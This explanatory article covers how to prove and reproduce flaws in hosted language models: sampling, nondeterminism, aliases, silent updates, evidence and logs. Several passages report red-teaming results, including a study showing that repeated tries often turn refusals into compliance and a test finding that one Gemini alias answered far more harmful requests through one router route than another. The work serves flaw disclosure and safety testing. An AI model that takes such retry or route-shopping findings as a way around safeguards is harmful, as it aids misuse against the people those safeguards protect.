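# Proving and reproducing flaws in AI models that answer at random and change without notice

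## Why one failing example does not settle the matter

A language model is a computer program that writes text by choosing one short piece at a time. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their largest models on their own machines or a partner's. Other people use these models over the internet, through a chat window or an API, which lets one piece of software send requests to another. Users and outside researchers often find behaviour that the company did not want, such as a chatbot giving out private data, and can send a flaw report. The sender is called the reporter, and the organisation that receives the report is called the developer.

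A developer will normally try to reproduce the reported behaviour before spending money on it. This is often quick with ordinary software, but a language model can give nine good answers to the same request and then a bad one, and the developer may have changed the service between the reporter's test and its own.

### The software case

Suppose version 4.2 of a photo viewer crashes whenever it opens an image whose file header gives a false width. The reporter makes one such image and sends it in with the version number. That image is a proof of concept, an input or program that shows someone can trigger the fault. An engineer installs version 4.2, opens the image and sees the viewer crash. She writes a patch, releases it as version 4.3 and opens the image again. This time the viewer displays an error message and keeps running. With one file, she has confirmed that the fault existed and that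 the patch removed it, at least for that input.

The coordination centre CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, takes reports of vulnerabilities and passes them to the companies concerned. In its *Request Guidelines*, it asks for the exact software or model version, how the reporter found the problem, and code or instructions that demonstrate it. CERT/CC's guide to coordinated disclosure says that each organisation that receives a case may need to validate it independently. This takes little effort when a file triggers the failure every time. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026), a study of AI tools that validate vulnerabilities, uses the term "patched-counterfactual oracle" for the rerun after a patch, which checks that the proof works on the vulnerable version and stops working on the repaired one.

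Companies have become stricter about proof as AI-written reports have multiplied. In May 2026 the code-hosting company GitHub revised its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults, to reduce low-effort and AI-generated submissions. It now asks for proofs of concept that show a real security effect. *Ulysses* (2026), which describes that change, treats a working exploit as the strongest evidence for a vulnerability, because it shows that an attacker can reach the faulty code and succeed under the application's actual conditions. Neither a fluent description nor an AI model's own verdict that its attack worked shows this. From a sample of published advisories, *Ulysses* estimates that roughly half had no such proof.

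Even a genuine proof of concept does not always run. *Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) found that many leave out details that someone else needs to reproduce the fault. For example, a report on a fault in the Apache Tomcat web server did not name the platform its writer had tested on. Other proofs stop working because a library or an operating system has changed. Some software faults also depend on timing and appear only occasionally. So the photo viewer is a simple case. Still, when a proof fails because a detail is missing, someone can often find it, install the old version and reproduce the fault. But someone reporting a flaw in a hosted model has no old version to install, and the model's answers are random by design.

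### How a model picks the next word

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end.

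Temperature is the setting that controls how far the draw departs from the most probable token. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ and the temperature is *T*, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Take the simplest case, two candidate tokens with scores of 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the less likely token has a probability of 1 / (1 + e²), or 11.9%. Halving the temperature to 0.5 doubles the effective gap between the scores and cuts the figure to 1.8%. At temperature 2 it rises to 26.9%. The model and the request are the same in all three cases, yet the unlikely token comes up about fifteen times as often at the highest setting as at the lowest. As the temperature approaches zero the top token wins practically every time, and the answer ought to be the same on each run, although hosted models can give differing answers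 even at temperature zero.

A single draw can decide an entire answer. If the likelier of the two tokens opens a refusal and the other opens a reply that gives the user what they asked for, the rest of the text tends to follow from that opening, because each later token depends on the ones before it. At temperature 1, about one in eight people who send this request once will see the failure, and most of the others will see the refusal. Both groups will describe what happened accurately.

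Lowering the temperature is a mistake when testing for a failure that begins with an unlikely token, because it makes the failure rarer. A developer used to ordinary software might do it to get repeatable results, and so hide the failure they are testing for.

The reporter cannot change the temperature on several recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells programmers to remove the temperature setting from any request that uses the model's reasoning mode, and GPT-6 Astra has no option to switch reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says requests to Claude Fable 5.2 must also leave temperature out. For the earlier Claude Fable 5, the AWS page *Claude Fable 5* says requests must either set temperature to 1.0 or omit it. These models also generate working text before the answer, which adds random draws that the reporter may never see.

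For the same requests, OpenAI tells programmers to drop the option that returns token probabilities. A reporter therefore cannot look up how likely the bad answer was and has to estimate it by repeating the request and counting failures. An attempt is one fresh run of the same request under stated conditions, and the failure rate is the share of attempts in which the failure occurs.

### What stands behind a model's name

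Counting failures would be enough if the system under test did not change. The served system, which generates the answers, consists of the weights (the billions of numbers that training produces), hidden instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's message, filters, settings, tools such as a database search, and the route that a request takes through the company's machines. A change to any of these can change the failure rate.

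Model names add a further difficulty because some can refer to different versions over time. Such a name is called an alias. A snapshot is a version name, traditionally containing a date, that the provider intends to keep fixed. Requests to OpenAI's alias gpt-5.6, for example, go to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. Another alias, chat-latest, follows whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new versions under it on 5 May, 28 May, 24 June and 6 August. Someone who tried to reproduce an early June report using "chat-latest" in July would therefore have tested a different version.

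The form of a model's name doesn't reliably show whether the name is fixed or can move to a newer version. The changelog calls chat-latest a snapshot. At Anthropic, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the newest dated version of that model, while claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same form but is fixed. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls it a common misconception that such undated names follow the latest release, since only those of older models do.

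The answers a user gets from a model can change even when its name and weights stay the same. Anthropic promises not to alter the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID, but says that the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content) and the sampling logic can all change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. In February 2026 OpenAI reworked the software that runs GPT-5.2, making the model about 40% faster with the same weights. In March it repaired the component that reads images for GPT-5.4 and told customers that some image tasks might improve as a result. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes classifiers that check for cyber and biological misuse while an answer is being written, and adds that the company is continuously developing these safeguards. A reporter who got a dangerous answer on Monday may therefore find it blocked on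 Thursday, even though the model itself has not changed.

OpenAI announced the February and March changes, whereas a silent update changes the served system without users being told. Anthropic advises customers that if they notice unexpected differences on a stable model ID, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update. This implies that some customers will learn of an update from the model's behaviour. People who use a model inside another company's product are in an even worse position, because that company can rewrite the hidden instructions or switch models without publishing anything.

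### What counts as a flaw

People who report security flaws in software call them vulnerabilities, but the term fits language models badly. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE), the standard public catalogue of software faults, defines a vulnerability as a problem arising from a weakness that someone can exploit, with harm to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component. A hiring model that marks down applicants from one ethnic group may not meet this definition, because it can do so when nobody has attacked it and every component is working.

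Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, proposed the word "flaw" for this reason. They define it as unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". The definition covers both security holes and biased decisions, whether or not an attacker is involved. Whether a behaviour counts as a flaw also depends on what the developer has said the model is for. One of their examples is a malware detector whose maker states that it will miss one malicious file in ten, so a single missed file is expected behaviour. A miss rate of three in ten on a customer's files would be a flaw, but one missed file is not enough to establish that rate.

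The definition's weak point is that the developer writes the statement of intent. If the statement is vague, reporters have little to hold the company to, and Cattell and colleagues found the documentation for one model, from the French company Mistral, too sparse for their proposed process. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a shared reporting system, uses a broader definition under which a flaw can violate an explicit or an implicit policy. This covers obvious flaws that a vague statement would leave out, but it leaves more room for argument about less obvious ones. Cattell and colleagues expected disputes anyway, because reporters may submit samples that look damning but reveal no flaw, and developers may reject valid reports on statistical grounds that no outsider can check. To address this, they proposed an independent panel with access to the developer's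 data.

### Four different claims

Such an argument can start even when both sides are honest. In a hypothetical case, an online shop has an assistant on its website that answers questions about deliveries. It runs on a hosted model, with hidden instructions from the shop and a tool that looks up orders. A customer asks where her parcel is, and the reply contains another customer's order. She writes 10 wordings of the question and tries each 20 times, starting a new conversation for every attempt. She counts 14 failures in 200 attempts, or 7%, and reports this. The developer tries 10 times, sees no failure and replies that it cannot reproduce the problem.

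The developer's answer sounds like a rebuttal, but how much it rebuts depends on what the customer is claiming.

She may be claiming only that it happened once. An authentic record of one conversation is enough to support that claim, and later attempts without the failure don't disprove it, however many there are. Whether one occurrence matters is a separate question. Nobody expects a spam filter to catch everything, so a report of one missed email is of little use to its maker. Cattell and colleagues put Google's image classifier, which labelled a Black person as a gorilla, at the other extreme, and consider that error reportable even if it occurs only once. Disclosing one shop customer's purchases to another is much closer to the classifier's error than to the spam filter's.

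Or she may be claiming that it happens at a certain rate, 7% of attempts under the conditions she used. In that case the developer's 10 attempts do count as evidence, but only weak evidence, because if the true rate is 7%, ten attempts in a row will come out clean nearly half the time. Her claim also applies only to those conditions, so if the developer ran its attempts on an internal copy without the order-lookup tool, it measured a different system.

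A broader claim is that the failure is systematic, meaning that the assistant fails across a class of inputs, such as any question about a late parcel. The total of 14 failures does not establish this, because they could be spread over all 10 wordings or all come from one. The same doubt applies to the examples The New York Times submitted when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, which showed ChatGPT reproducing its articles word for word. Cattell and colleagues described the examples as challenging to replicate, and as outsiders they could not tell whether the newspaper had selected unusual outputs or had found systematic memorisation.

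Finally, she may be claiming that it still happens today. Her 200 attempts show only how the system behaved on the day she made them. If the shop rewrote its hidden instructions the following week, that change may have fixed the problem, perhaps by accident, before the developer's clean run. The clean run could equally be luck, and ten attempts are too few to tell which. Cattell and colleagues point out that, unlike with traditional software, users of hosted models cannot see which version they are using, and nobody outside the developer can reproduce a problem once the developer has fixed it. A fixed problem can also return in a later model. They therefore propose that the reporting system keep the data behind each accepted report and run it again from time to time.

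## Why the same request can get different answers

Hosted models don't reliably repeat their answers even at a temperature of zero, although that setting should make them do so. Anthropic's *Migration guide* reminds customers who use the setting for this purpose that it "never guaranteed identical outputs".

Horace He measured the variation in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download, answered the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended partway through the sentence about Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City", and the larger group split many more times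 later in the text.

Nobody would report either phrase as a flaw, but a split between a refusal and a compliant answer can arise in the same way.

### Rounding, batches and near-ties

Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,230 twice. Each time it gets 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230. If it adds the two 4s together first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. Thinking Machines Lab shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and got 102 different totals, nearly all of them wrong by a tiny amount.

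A model performs a vast number of these additions for every token. Their order must vary when the answer changes, because the same order would produce the same rounding errors and therefore the same answer.

A common explanation is that the variation comes from concurrency. The graphics processing unit (GPU) that runs the model has many cores working at the same time. If it added their partial results in whichever order the cores finished, the total would vary at random. Thinking Machines Lab quotes *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) as an example of this view.

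Horace He objects that a GPU can repeat the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and get exactly the same result each time, even though its cores run concurrently. A GPU adds numbers in order of arrival only when it uses an operation called an atomic add. The forward pass, which turns the text so far into scores for the next token, typically uses none. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests twice, it will compute the same results.

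In practice the set of requests is never the same, because other people are using the server too. To save time, the server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. When a batch is large, each core carries out whole sums by itself. When a batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding. The number of other users therefore affects the arithmetic behind an answer, although their words don't leak into it.

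The post demonstrates this with one row of numbers multiplied by a matrix, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differ, although each is the same on every repeat. The order of addition can also depend on how much of a prompt the server has already processed and stored, so a reporter's second attempt may use slightly different arithmetic from the first even when the server has few other requests.

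Most of these differences are far too small to affect the choice of token, but they matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run of the same model on the same question gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. At temperature zero, the first run wrote "know" and the second wrote "have". From then on, the model was continuing two different texts, so the answers could diverge further.

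### What repeatable answers cost

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a GPU. Thinking Machines Lab wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. It had to change normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention, the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since only the arithmetic had changed.

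The new kernels were slower. In a test on a smaller model, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens. The repeatable version took 55 seconds at first and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel, still 62% longer than the standard software. Thinking Machines Lab had made little effort to optimise it, and others soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang, a widely used program for running models. SGLang's repeatable version also works at temperatures above zero.

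*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, LLM-42, which generates text the fast way and periodically checks it against a repeatable calculation. If the two differ, LLM-42 goes back and corrects the text. Only requests that require repeatable answers need the extra computation.

Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can therefore choose repeatable answers. vLLM, another program for running models, offers batch invariance as an option, and its *Batch invariance* describes the default as non-deterministic. A reporter who tests a hosted model has to accept whichever mode the provider uses.

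### Different machines

Batch size is one of several hardware conditions that can differ between a reporter's test and a developer's. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS paper by Yuan and colleagues, tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero. The tests used 12 combinations of GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four), and batch size (three sizes).

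The largest differences appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups, and the length of its answers had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens. With 12 results, a standard deviation of 9.15 is only possible if the highest and lowest are at least 17 points apart. The phrase "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the abstract could be misread as the size of that gap.

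AIME exaggerates the effect because it has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. The two models that didn't write out long reasoning also varied much less on AIME, by under 2 points. Long reasoning contains more near-ties and more text in which an early difference can grow.

The number format also affects how often answers differ. Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps few digits. In BF16, over 90% of the DeepSeek model's answers on MATH500 diverged at some point when the set-up changed. In a 32-bit format, only 2.2% did, but memory use and running time doubled.

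These results are for temperature zero, where the text ought to be identical. The study also ran the models at a temperature of 0.7 and averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem. The standard deviation between set-ups was below one point for every model and number format. Rounding therefore probably has little effect on a reporter's results if they count failures over many attempts at an ordinary temperature. It is a much bigger obstacle for someone trying to reproduce one particular answer word for word.

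Even with batch-invariant kernels, results can differ between types of GPU. Cooper and colleagues explain that the standard software picks different kernels for different chips, and that the chips' fast matrix units round in ways Nvidia has not documented. The team wrote kernels that avoid those units and always add in the same order. On three generations of Nvidia GPUs, these kernels gave bit-identical results for the linear layers, which account for most of a model's arithmetic. Without something similar, a developer who reruns a reported request on a newer GPU may get a different text even at the same batch size.

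### What a seed fixes

Above temperature zero, the software uses random numbers to choose tokens. It generates them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always produces the same series.

A program can choose a token by dividing the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then picking the token whose share contains a randomly drawn number. In the earlier example with two tokens at temperature 1, the likelier token gets the range from 0 to 0.8808 and the other gets the rest. Two runs with the same seed draw the same number, so if that number is 0.35, both choose the likelier token. But rounding can still move the boundary between the shares. If the number drawn is 0.8807 and the boundary moves to 0.8806 in one of the runs, the two runs choose different tokens. The seed also doesn't fix the model version, the hidden instructions or the results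 of a database search.

A fixed seed is also unsuitable for measuring a failure rate. On a perfectly repeatable system, 200 attempts with one seed would all give the same result, so the measured rate would be either 0% or 100%. To measure the rate, a reporter has to vary the seed or leave it unset so that the provider picks a new one each time. Recording the seed of a failed attempt is still useful because the developer can rerun the attempt with the same seed.

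Providers have been moving away from such controls:

- Google Cloud still offers a seed. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the model makes a best effort to repeat its answer, without a guarantee.
- OpenAI's older interface has a seed on the same terms, but OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now marks it as deprecated. OpenAI recommends its newer Responses interface for new projects, and a developer who asked about the change on the company's forum, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, could find no way to set a seed there.
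- Microsoft also hosts OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* says it is "not uncommon" for answers to vary even when the seed and the identifier for the server's configuration are both the same.
- Anthropic's migration guide doesn't mention a seed.

Some models no longer let users change the temperature, and a person reporting a flaw may not notice. Anthropic's newer Opus models reject any request that sets a temperature other than the default. But Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts the request and ignores the value, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Someone could run 200 attempts on it "at temperature zero", get no error and submit a report that misstates the test conditions.

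### How often refusals change

In a report about dangerous answers, whether the model refuses each time matters more than whether the text is identical. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

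Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across their 20 answers. With only five answers per request, the range was 5% to 12% at temperature zero and 13% to 24% at temperature 1. These two ranges would probably rise with more answers.

The grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sometimes gave identical texts different labels, which accounts for at least 9 of the 81 requests whose label changed for Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero. Having a separate label for partial compliance also inflates the count. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label, but 11.4% switched between refusal and compliance if partial compliance counts as refusal, and 17.8% did if it counts as compliance.

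In the temperature-zero results, differences in the text seldom changed the decision. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical texts for only 17.6% of requests, but its label changed for only 9.2%.

Refusals were least stable on subjects where the rules are unclear. Larsen sorted the requests to one model, Llama 3.1, by keyword. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. 89% of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A single clean attempt is therefore stronger evidence on some subjects than on others.

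Larsen also estimated how many tries an attacker would need. The median was two tries for the 454 of 3,504 combinations of model and request in which the model complied fully at least once. But 20 answers will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a hundred attempts, so the estimate mostly leaves out rare failures, which are the hardest to reproduce. The four models are small, and Larsen ran them without hidden instructions or safety filters. Larger hosted models may be steadier or less steady.

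### Context and wording

Two people who type the same sentence often send the model different text, because the software adds its own material. This change in the text can shift the probabilities by any amount, whereas rounding can change the result only when the leading options are nearly tied.

The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the instructions at the start of every conversation. When Cooper and colleagues compared GPUs, some of their tests ran past midnight, so the model received a different date partway through. This raised the share of prompts with different answers on different GPUs by up to 37.6 percentage points. With a fixed date, there would have been no difference. It looked like a hardware effect until they noticed that the date had changed. A developer who reruns a report the next morning could make the same mistake.

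Earlier turns of a conversation have a similar effect, because the model receives them again with each new message. The online shop's customer avoided this by starting a new conversation for every attempt. Some chat products also save facts about a user and add them to later conversations, so a new conversation isn't always a clean start. If a reporter has spent a week testing jailbreaks, the model's input may include notes about those tests that are missing from the developer's test account.

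Tool results change when the data behind them changes. When the customer first asked about her parcel, the order tool may have returned a delayed order and a second record with a similar number. By the time the developer tried, the parcel might have arrived, and the tool would have returned something else. The developer's ten clean attempts would then have given the model a different input, even though the question was identical.

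Small rewordings can change the answer because the model works with tokens. "Where's my parcel?" and "Where is my package?" mean the same thing to a person, but they are different sequences of tokens and can lead to different probabilities from the first word of the answer. In Larsen's study, requests with openly harmful words such as "bomb" tended to get more consistent answers, and requests of several sentences tended to get less consistent ones, though both correlations were weak (0.18 and −0.21). This is only indirect evidence about wording, because the study compared different requests rather than rewordings of the same one.

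### What each side can control

A reporter who uses an API controls the wording, the earlier turns, and any instructions and tools they add. They can start every attempt with an empty conversation, put a fixed date in their instructions, and set a seed if the provider offers one. They can also replace a live tool with saved results so that each attempt gets the same data. A person using the model inside another company's product controls much less. The shop's customer could choose her words and start a new conversation, but she couldn't read the hidden instructions or stop the order database from changing.

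Whoever runs the model chooses the GPU type, number format and kernels. The shop and the model's provider each control part of the setup, and neither can fully reconstruct the failed request without the other's records.

Neither the reporter nor the developer controls how many people are using the service or what an outside website contains when a search tool reads it. The developer can save the website's text and supply it again later, and can use batch-invariant kernels to keep the load from affecting the answer. But a rerun with those kernels will reliably reproduce the original answer only if the original request also used them, with the same seed and type of GPU.

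## Recording which system was tested

A reporter should record the test conditions when they first see the failure, because some details cannot be recovered once someone closes a chat window, edits a web page or updates the service.

| What to keep | Why |
|---|---|
| The exact request, with all earlier turns, instructions and attached files | The model receives all of this text, and a small difference can change the answer |
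| The model name in the request and the version string in the response | The name may be an alias, and the returned string is sometimes more specific |
| The provider and the route (app, API, router or another company's product) | Each can add its own instructions and filters |
| The settings, with "default" for any left alone | Settings change the odds of a failure, and defaults can change later |
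| The tools available and what each one returned | A later search or database query may return something else |
| The account type, country, custom instructions and stored memory | They can change what the model receives and which features are switched on |
| The date, time and time zone | The developer can compare them with its own list of updates |
| The request or conversation identifier | The provider can use it to find its own log |
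| Every attempt, including clean ones and error messages | Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the failures alone |

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, the version, the access channel and the reporter's location, which determines the laws that apply. Anthropic's Claude, for example, is available on a website, through an API and inside other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Most of the 12 reporting systems in the survey collect only the model's name or leave the other details to a free-text box. The sample report for FLARE-AI gives the version as "GPT-3.5-Turbo" and lists ChatGPT, the API and OpenAI's Playground together as the system, so a developer can't tell from those fields which of the three the reporter used. A reporter may have to put such details in the description of the flaw, and should write "unknown" rather than guess.

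Stored memory is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the conversation. The programmer Simon Willison, citing an investigation by Johann Rehberger, explains that ChatGPT keeps a detailed summary of a user's past conversations and inserts it into each new one. Willison gives a prompt that makes ChatGPT print most of this summary. A reporter can save the result, although the model may not copy the summary exactly. Repeating the test with memory switched off also helps, because a failure that still occurs doesn't depend on the stored summary.

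If the online shop's customer had kept only her failed conversations, the developer couldn't have worked out the failure rate or seen how the failures were spread across her wordings. API users should save each raw response, because it usually contains the version string and an identifier as well as the text.

### One alias, two routes

The route a request takes to a model can greatly affect test results. In June 2026 a researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests to Google's alias gemini-3.1-pro-preview, both directly through Google's API and through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to models from many companies. Eleven AI models from different companies graded the answers. By their median count, the model answered 57% of the requests harmfully through OpenRouter and 12% through Google's API.

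If someone had tested the model through OpenRouter and reported only the model's name, Google could have run the same requests on its own API and found about a fifth as many harmful answers. Google might then have concluded that the report was exaggerated, even though both counts were correct.

The researcher had seen a difference before, but in tests on different days, and Google or OpenRouter could have changed something in between. This time the researcher sent both copies of each request at the same moment, with the same wording, temperature and length limit, and used a hash to check that the accompanying instructions were identical. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if even one character of the text does.

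The researcher repeated the comparison three days later with a stricter measure, which counted only answers with an explicit marker that the model had accepted the request. Through OpenRouter, the model accepted 57 of the 100 requests on both days, but its decision changed on 36 of the 100. Through Google's API, the strict count was 6 of 99 on the first day and 3 of 99 on the second. Most of Google's answers contained no marker, so the strict measure missed some harmful ones and made the gap between the two services look wider than the graders had found.

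In another control, the researcher sent both copies of each request through OpenRouter. If the test itself had been creating the gap, a gap should have appeared here too. The model accepted 19 of 100 requests in one set and 16 of 83 in the other, or about 19% in both. The second set was smaller because 17 attempts ended in transmission errors. Counting those errors as refusals would have lowered the second rate to 16%, so a reporter should record errors separately. Among the 83 requests with two answers, the model accepted only the first copy 9 times and only the second copy 9 times. In the original comparison, it had accepted 51 requests only through OpenRouter and none only through Google.

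The gap came almost entirely from the less dangerous requests. The researcher put 14 requests in the most severe group, which included explosives and poisoning. The model accepted 2 of these through OpenRouter and 1 through Google. Of the other 85, it accepted 55 through OpenRouter and 5 through Google. A developer who checked only the most severe requests would have found almost no difference between the two routes, so a reporter should list the result for each request as well as the total.

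### The version string

OpenRouter lets customers choose between two routes to this model, which it labels as Google's Vertex and AI Studio services. On 23 June the researcher tested each separately. By the strict measure, the model accepted 27 of 100 requests through Vertex and 2 of 99 through AI Studio. Both routes returned the same version string, gemini-3.1-pro-preview-20260219, so someone who recorded only the string could not have told which route they had tested.

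To check that the difference wasn't due to chance, the researcher sent 20 of the requests five times through each route. The average acceptance rate was 23% through Vertex and 2% through AI Studio, and AI Studio didn't have the higher rate on any of the 20. Rounding differences between machines would be unlikely to favour one route so consistently.

The results for the dated string also changed over time. When the researcher sent the 100 requests through OpenRouter without choosing a route, the strict measure gave these results:

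| Date in June 2026 | Requests accepted |
|---|---|
| 11 June | 57% |
| 14 June | 57% |
| 19 June (two runs) | 35% and 39% |
| 23 June | 19% |

Runs on the same day differed by only a few points, so chance is unlikely to explain a fall of 38 points. OpenRouter may have sent more of the later requests to AI Studio, but that can't explain the whole fall, because even Vertex alone reached only 27% on 23 June and no mixture of the two routes that day would have produced 57%. Something had probably changed on at least one route while the version string stayed the same.

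The test doesn't show what differed between the routes. Google's adjustable safety filters were probably not responsible, because turning them off on Google's own API left the strict count about the same (3 of 100 with the filters off, 4 of 80 with the default filters). A hidden instruction could be the cause. In 73% of the refusals from Google's API, the model cited a "strict refusal" rule that was not in the instructions the researcher had sent. The share was about 11% on the AI Studio route and zero on the Vertex route. In *Issue: Gemini 3.1 Pro charges tokens for safety-rejected requests*, a user on Google's developer forum complained that Google adds a hidden safety prompt and that nothing in the response reveals it. But a model can invent a rule and cite it, so its explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of its instructions.

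This was one person's test of one alias through one router, with 100 requests and mostly a single answer to each. It shows that a large difference can exist behind a name, but not how common such differences are. The researcher couldn't confirm that OpenRouter's route labels matched the Google services they named, or see what OpenRouter forwarded to Google. If OpenRouter altered the requests, a single system at Google could have produced both sets of results. The test of the two separate routes is also hard to repeat without OpenRouter, because Google's own API rejects the dated name.

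Two less careful accounts, neither a controlled test, describe similar experiences. In *Same model, different provider, different structured output*, a software team found that a failing request sometimes passed when rerun. The team had nearly built a workaround before noticing that its OpenRouter setting chose the provider by response time, so identical requests could go to different providers. Lucio's *Google Does Not Serve All Models Equally* describes answers getting worse after Lucio switched off an OpenRouter option that used its own Vertex account. A reporter can avoid the problem by keeping the route fixed, switching off automatic fallback to other providers and saving the provider label from every response.

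The researcher's last comparison supports keeping the full context. On the Vertex route, changing one label in the instructions reduced the acceptance rate from 24% to 4%, over about 300 answers for each version of the instructions. The requests, route and version string stayed the same. A reporter summarising the instructions from memory could easily leave out that label.

### Screenshots and shared links

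A detailed report is of little use if the developer suspects it is fake. In May 2024 people shared screenshots of many strange answers from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of Google's search results. Google's *AI Overviews* says that a very large number of the screenshots were fakes, including some that appeared to show dangerous answers about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. Other bad answers were real, such as advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

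Google encouraged people who saw the screenshots to run the search themselves. This is a reasonable first check, but failing to reproduce an answer doesn't prove that the screenshot is fake, partly because Google made more than a dozen technical improvements after the complaints began.

Anyone can fake a screenshot without image-editing software by changing the text of a web page in their browser before taking the picture. A genuine screenshot is useful for showing how an answer looked, but it usually leaves out the earlier turns of the conversation and the settings.

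A shared link is better evidence than a screenshot because the provider's own website displays the conversation. Faking one would require making the provider store a false conversation, which is much harder than editing a picture. But the content behind a link can change. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal account shows the conversation as it stood when the user created the link, though the user can later update the content at the same address. A link from a company workspace can include messages added after sharing, and only eligible members of that workspace can open it. Deleting the conversation also removes the link. A developer should therefore save a copy on the day the report arrives and note the time.

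A link can also omit part of what happened. ChatGPT users can share a single response without the question that led to it. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can edit earlier prompts, regenerate answers and delete messages, so one conversation may have several branches. Someone could regenerate an answer 30 times and share only the one bad answer, and a reader might think the model had failed at the first attempt.

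Instructions outside the conversation are harder to detect. ChatGPT lets users write custom instructions, which the software adds to their conversations. A person could use these to tell the model to insult them at a certain point, then share a conversation in which the insult seems unprompted.

A user of a Turkish website posted a link to a chat in which ChatGPT, while helping with some code, produced a racist insult and then denied it. In *A bug or Custom instruction?*, people on OpenAI's forum discussed whether custom instructions could have caused this. One person replied that a shared chat displays a notice if its owner used custom instructions, and that this chat had no notice. Another user wrote, in *Bug when editing the first prompt in a continued conversation*, that the notice remains even if someone continues the conversation and shares it again.

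If that is right, the missing notice is some evidence that the insult was a real failure. But the notice shows only that instructions existed, not their text. OpenAI's page on sharing doesn't mention the notice, so some current links may not display it. A missing notice also doesn't rule out that stored memory influenced the response.

Shared links also carry a privacy risk. Fortune's *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reported that shared Claude conversations had appeared in Google's search results and that many of the links still worked for people who had them. The shop's customer would be unwise to send a public link, because her conversation contains another person's order.

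### The provider's own logs

A provider can avoid most of these problems by looking up the conversation in its own logs. The logs can include everything the service received and returned, including hidden instructions the reporter never saw and custom instructions the reporter may have concealed. The provider needs an identifier to find the right entry. Longpre and colleagues include a field for a session identifier in FLARE-AI, but several of the developers they consulted wanted a more reliable method than manual entry, such as an automatically generated link. Microsoft asks people reporting flaws for a conversation ID.

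Reporters need to label each identifier, because a service may use several kinds. In the dispute about the Turkish insult, the person asking for help posted the identifier of a single message. Another participant apparently took it for the address of the shared chat, although the original link was in the first post, and suggested that the owner might have deleted the chat to hide custom instructions. OpenAI lets personal users download their data, including a file that lists the link identifier and conversation identifier for each shared chat, so a reporter can supply both.

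Evidence of a failure is sometimes spread across the logs of several companies. The shop's customer could give the shop her conversation number, but the company that provides the model probably couldn't use it to find the request. The shop would have to find the matching API request and pass on its identifier. If one of the companies had already deleted its log, that part of the evidence would be gone.

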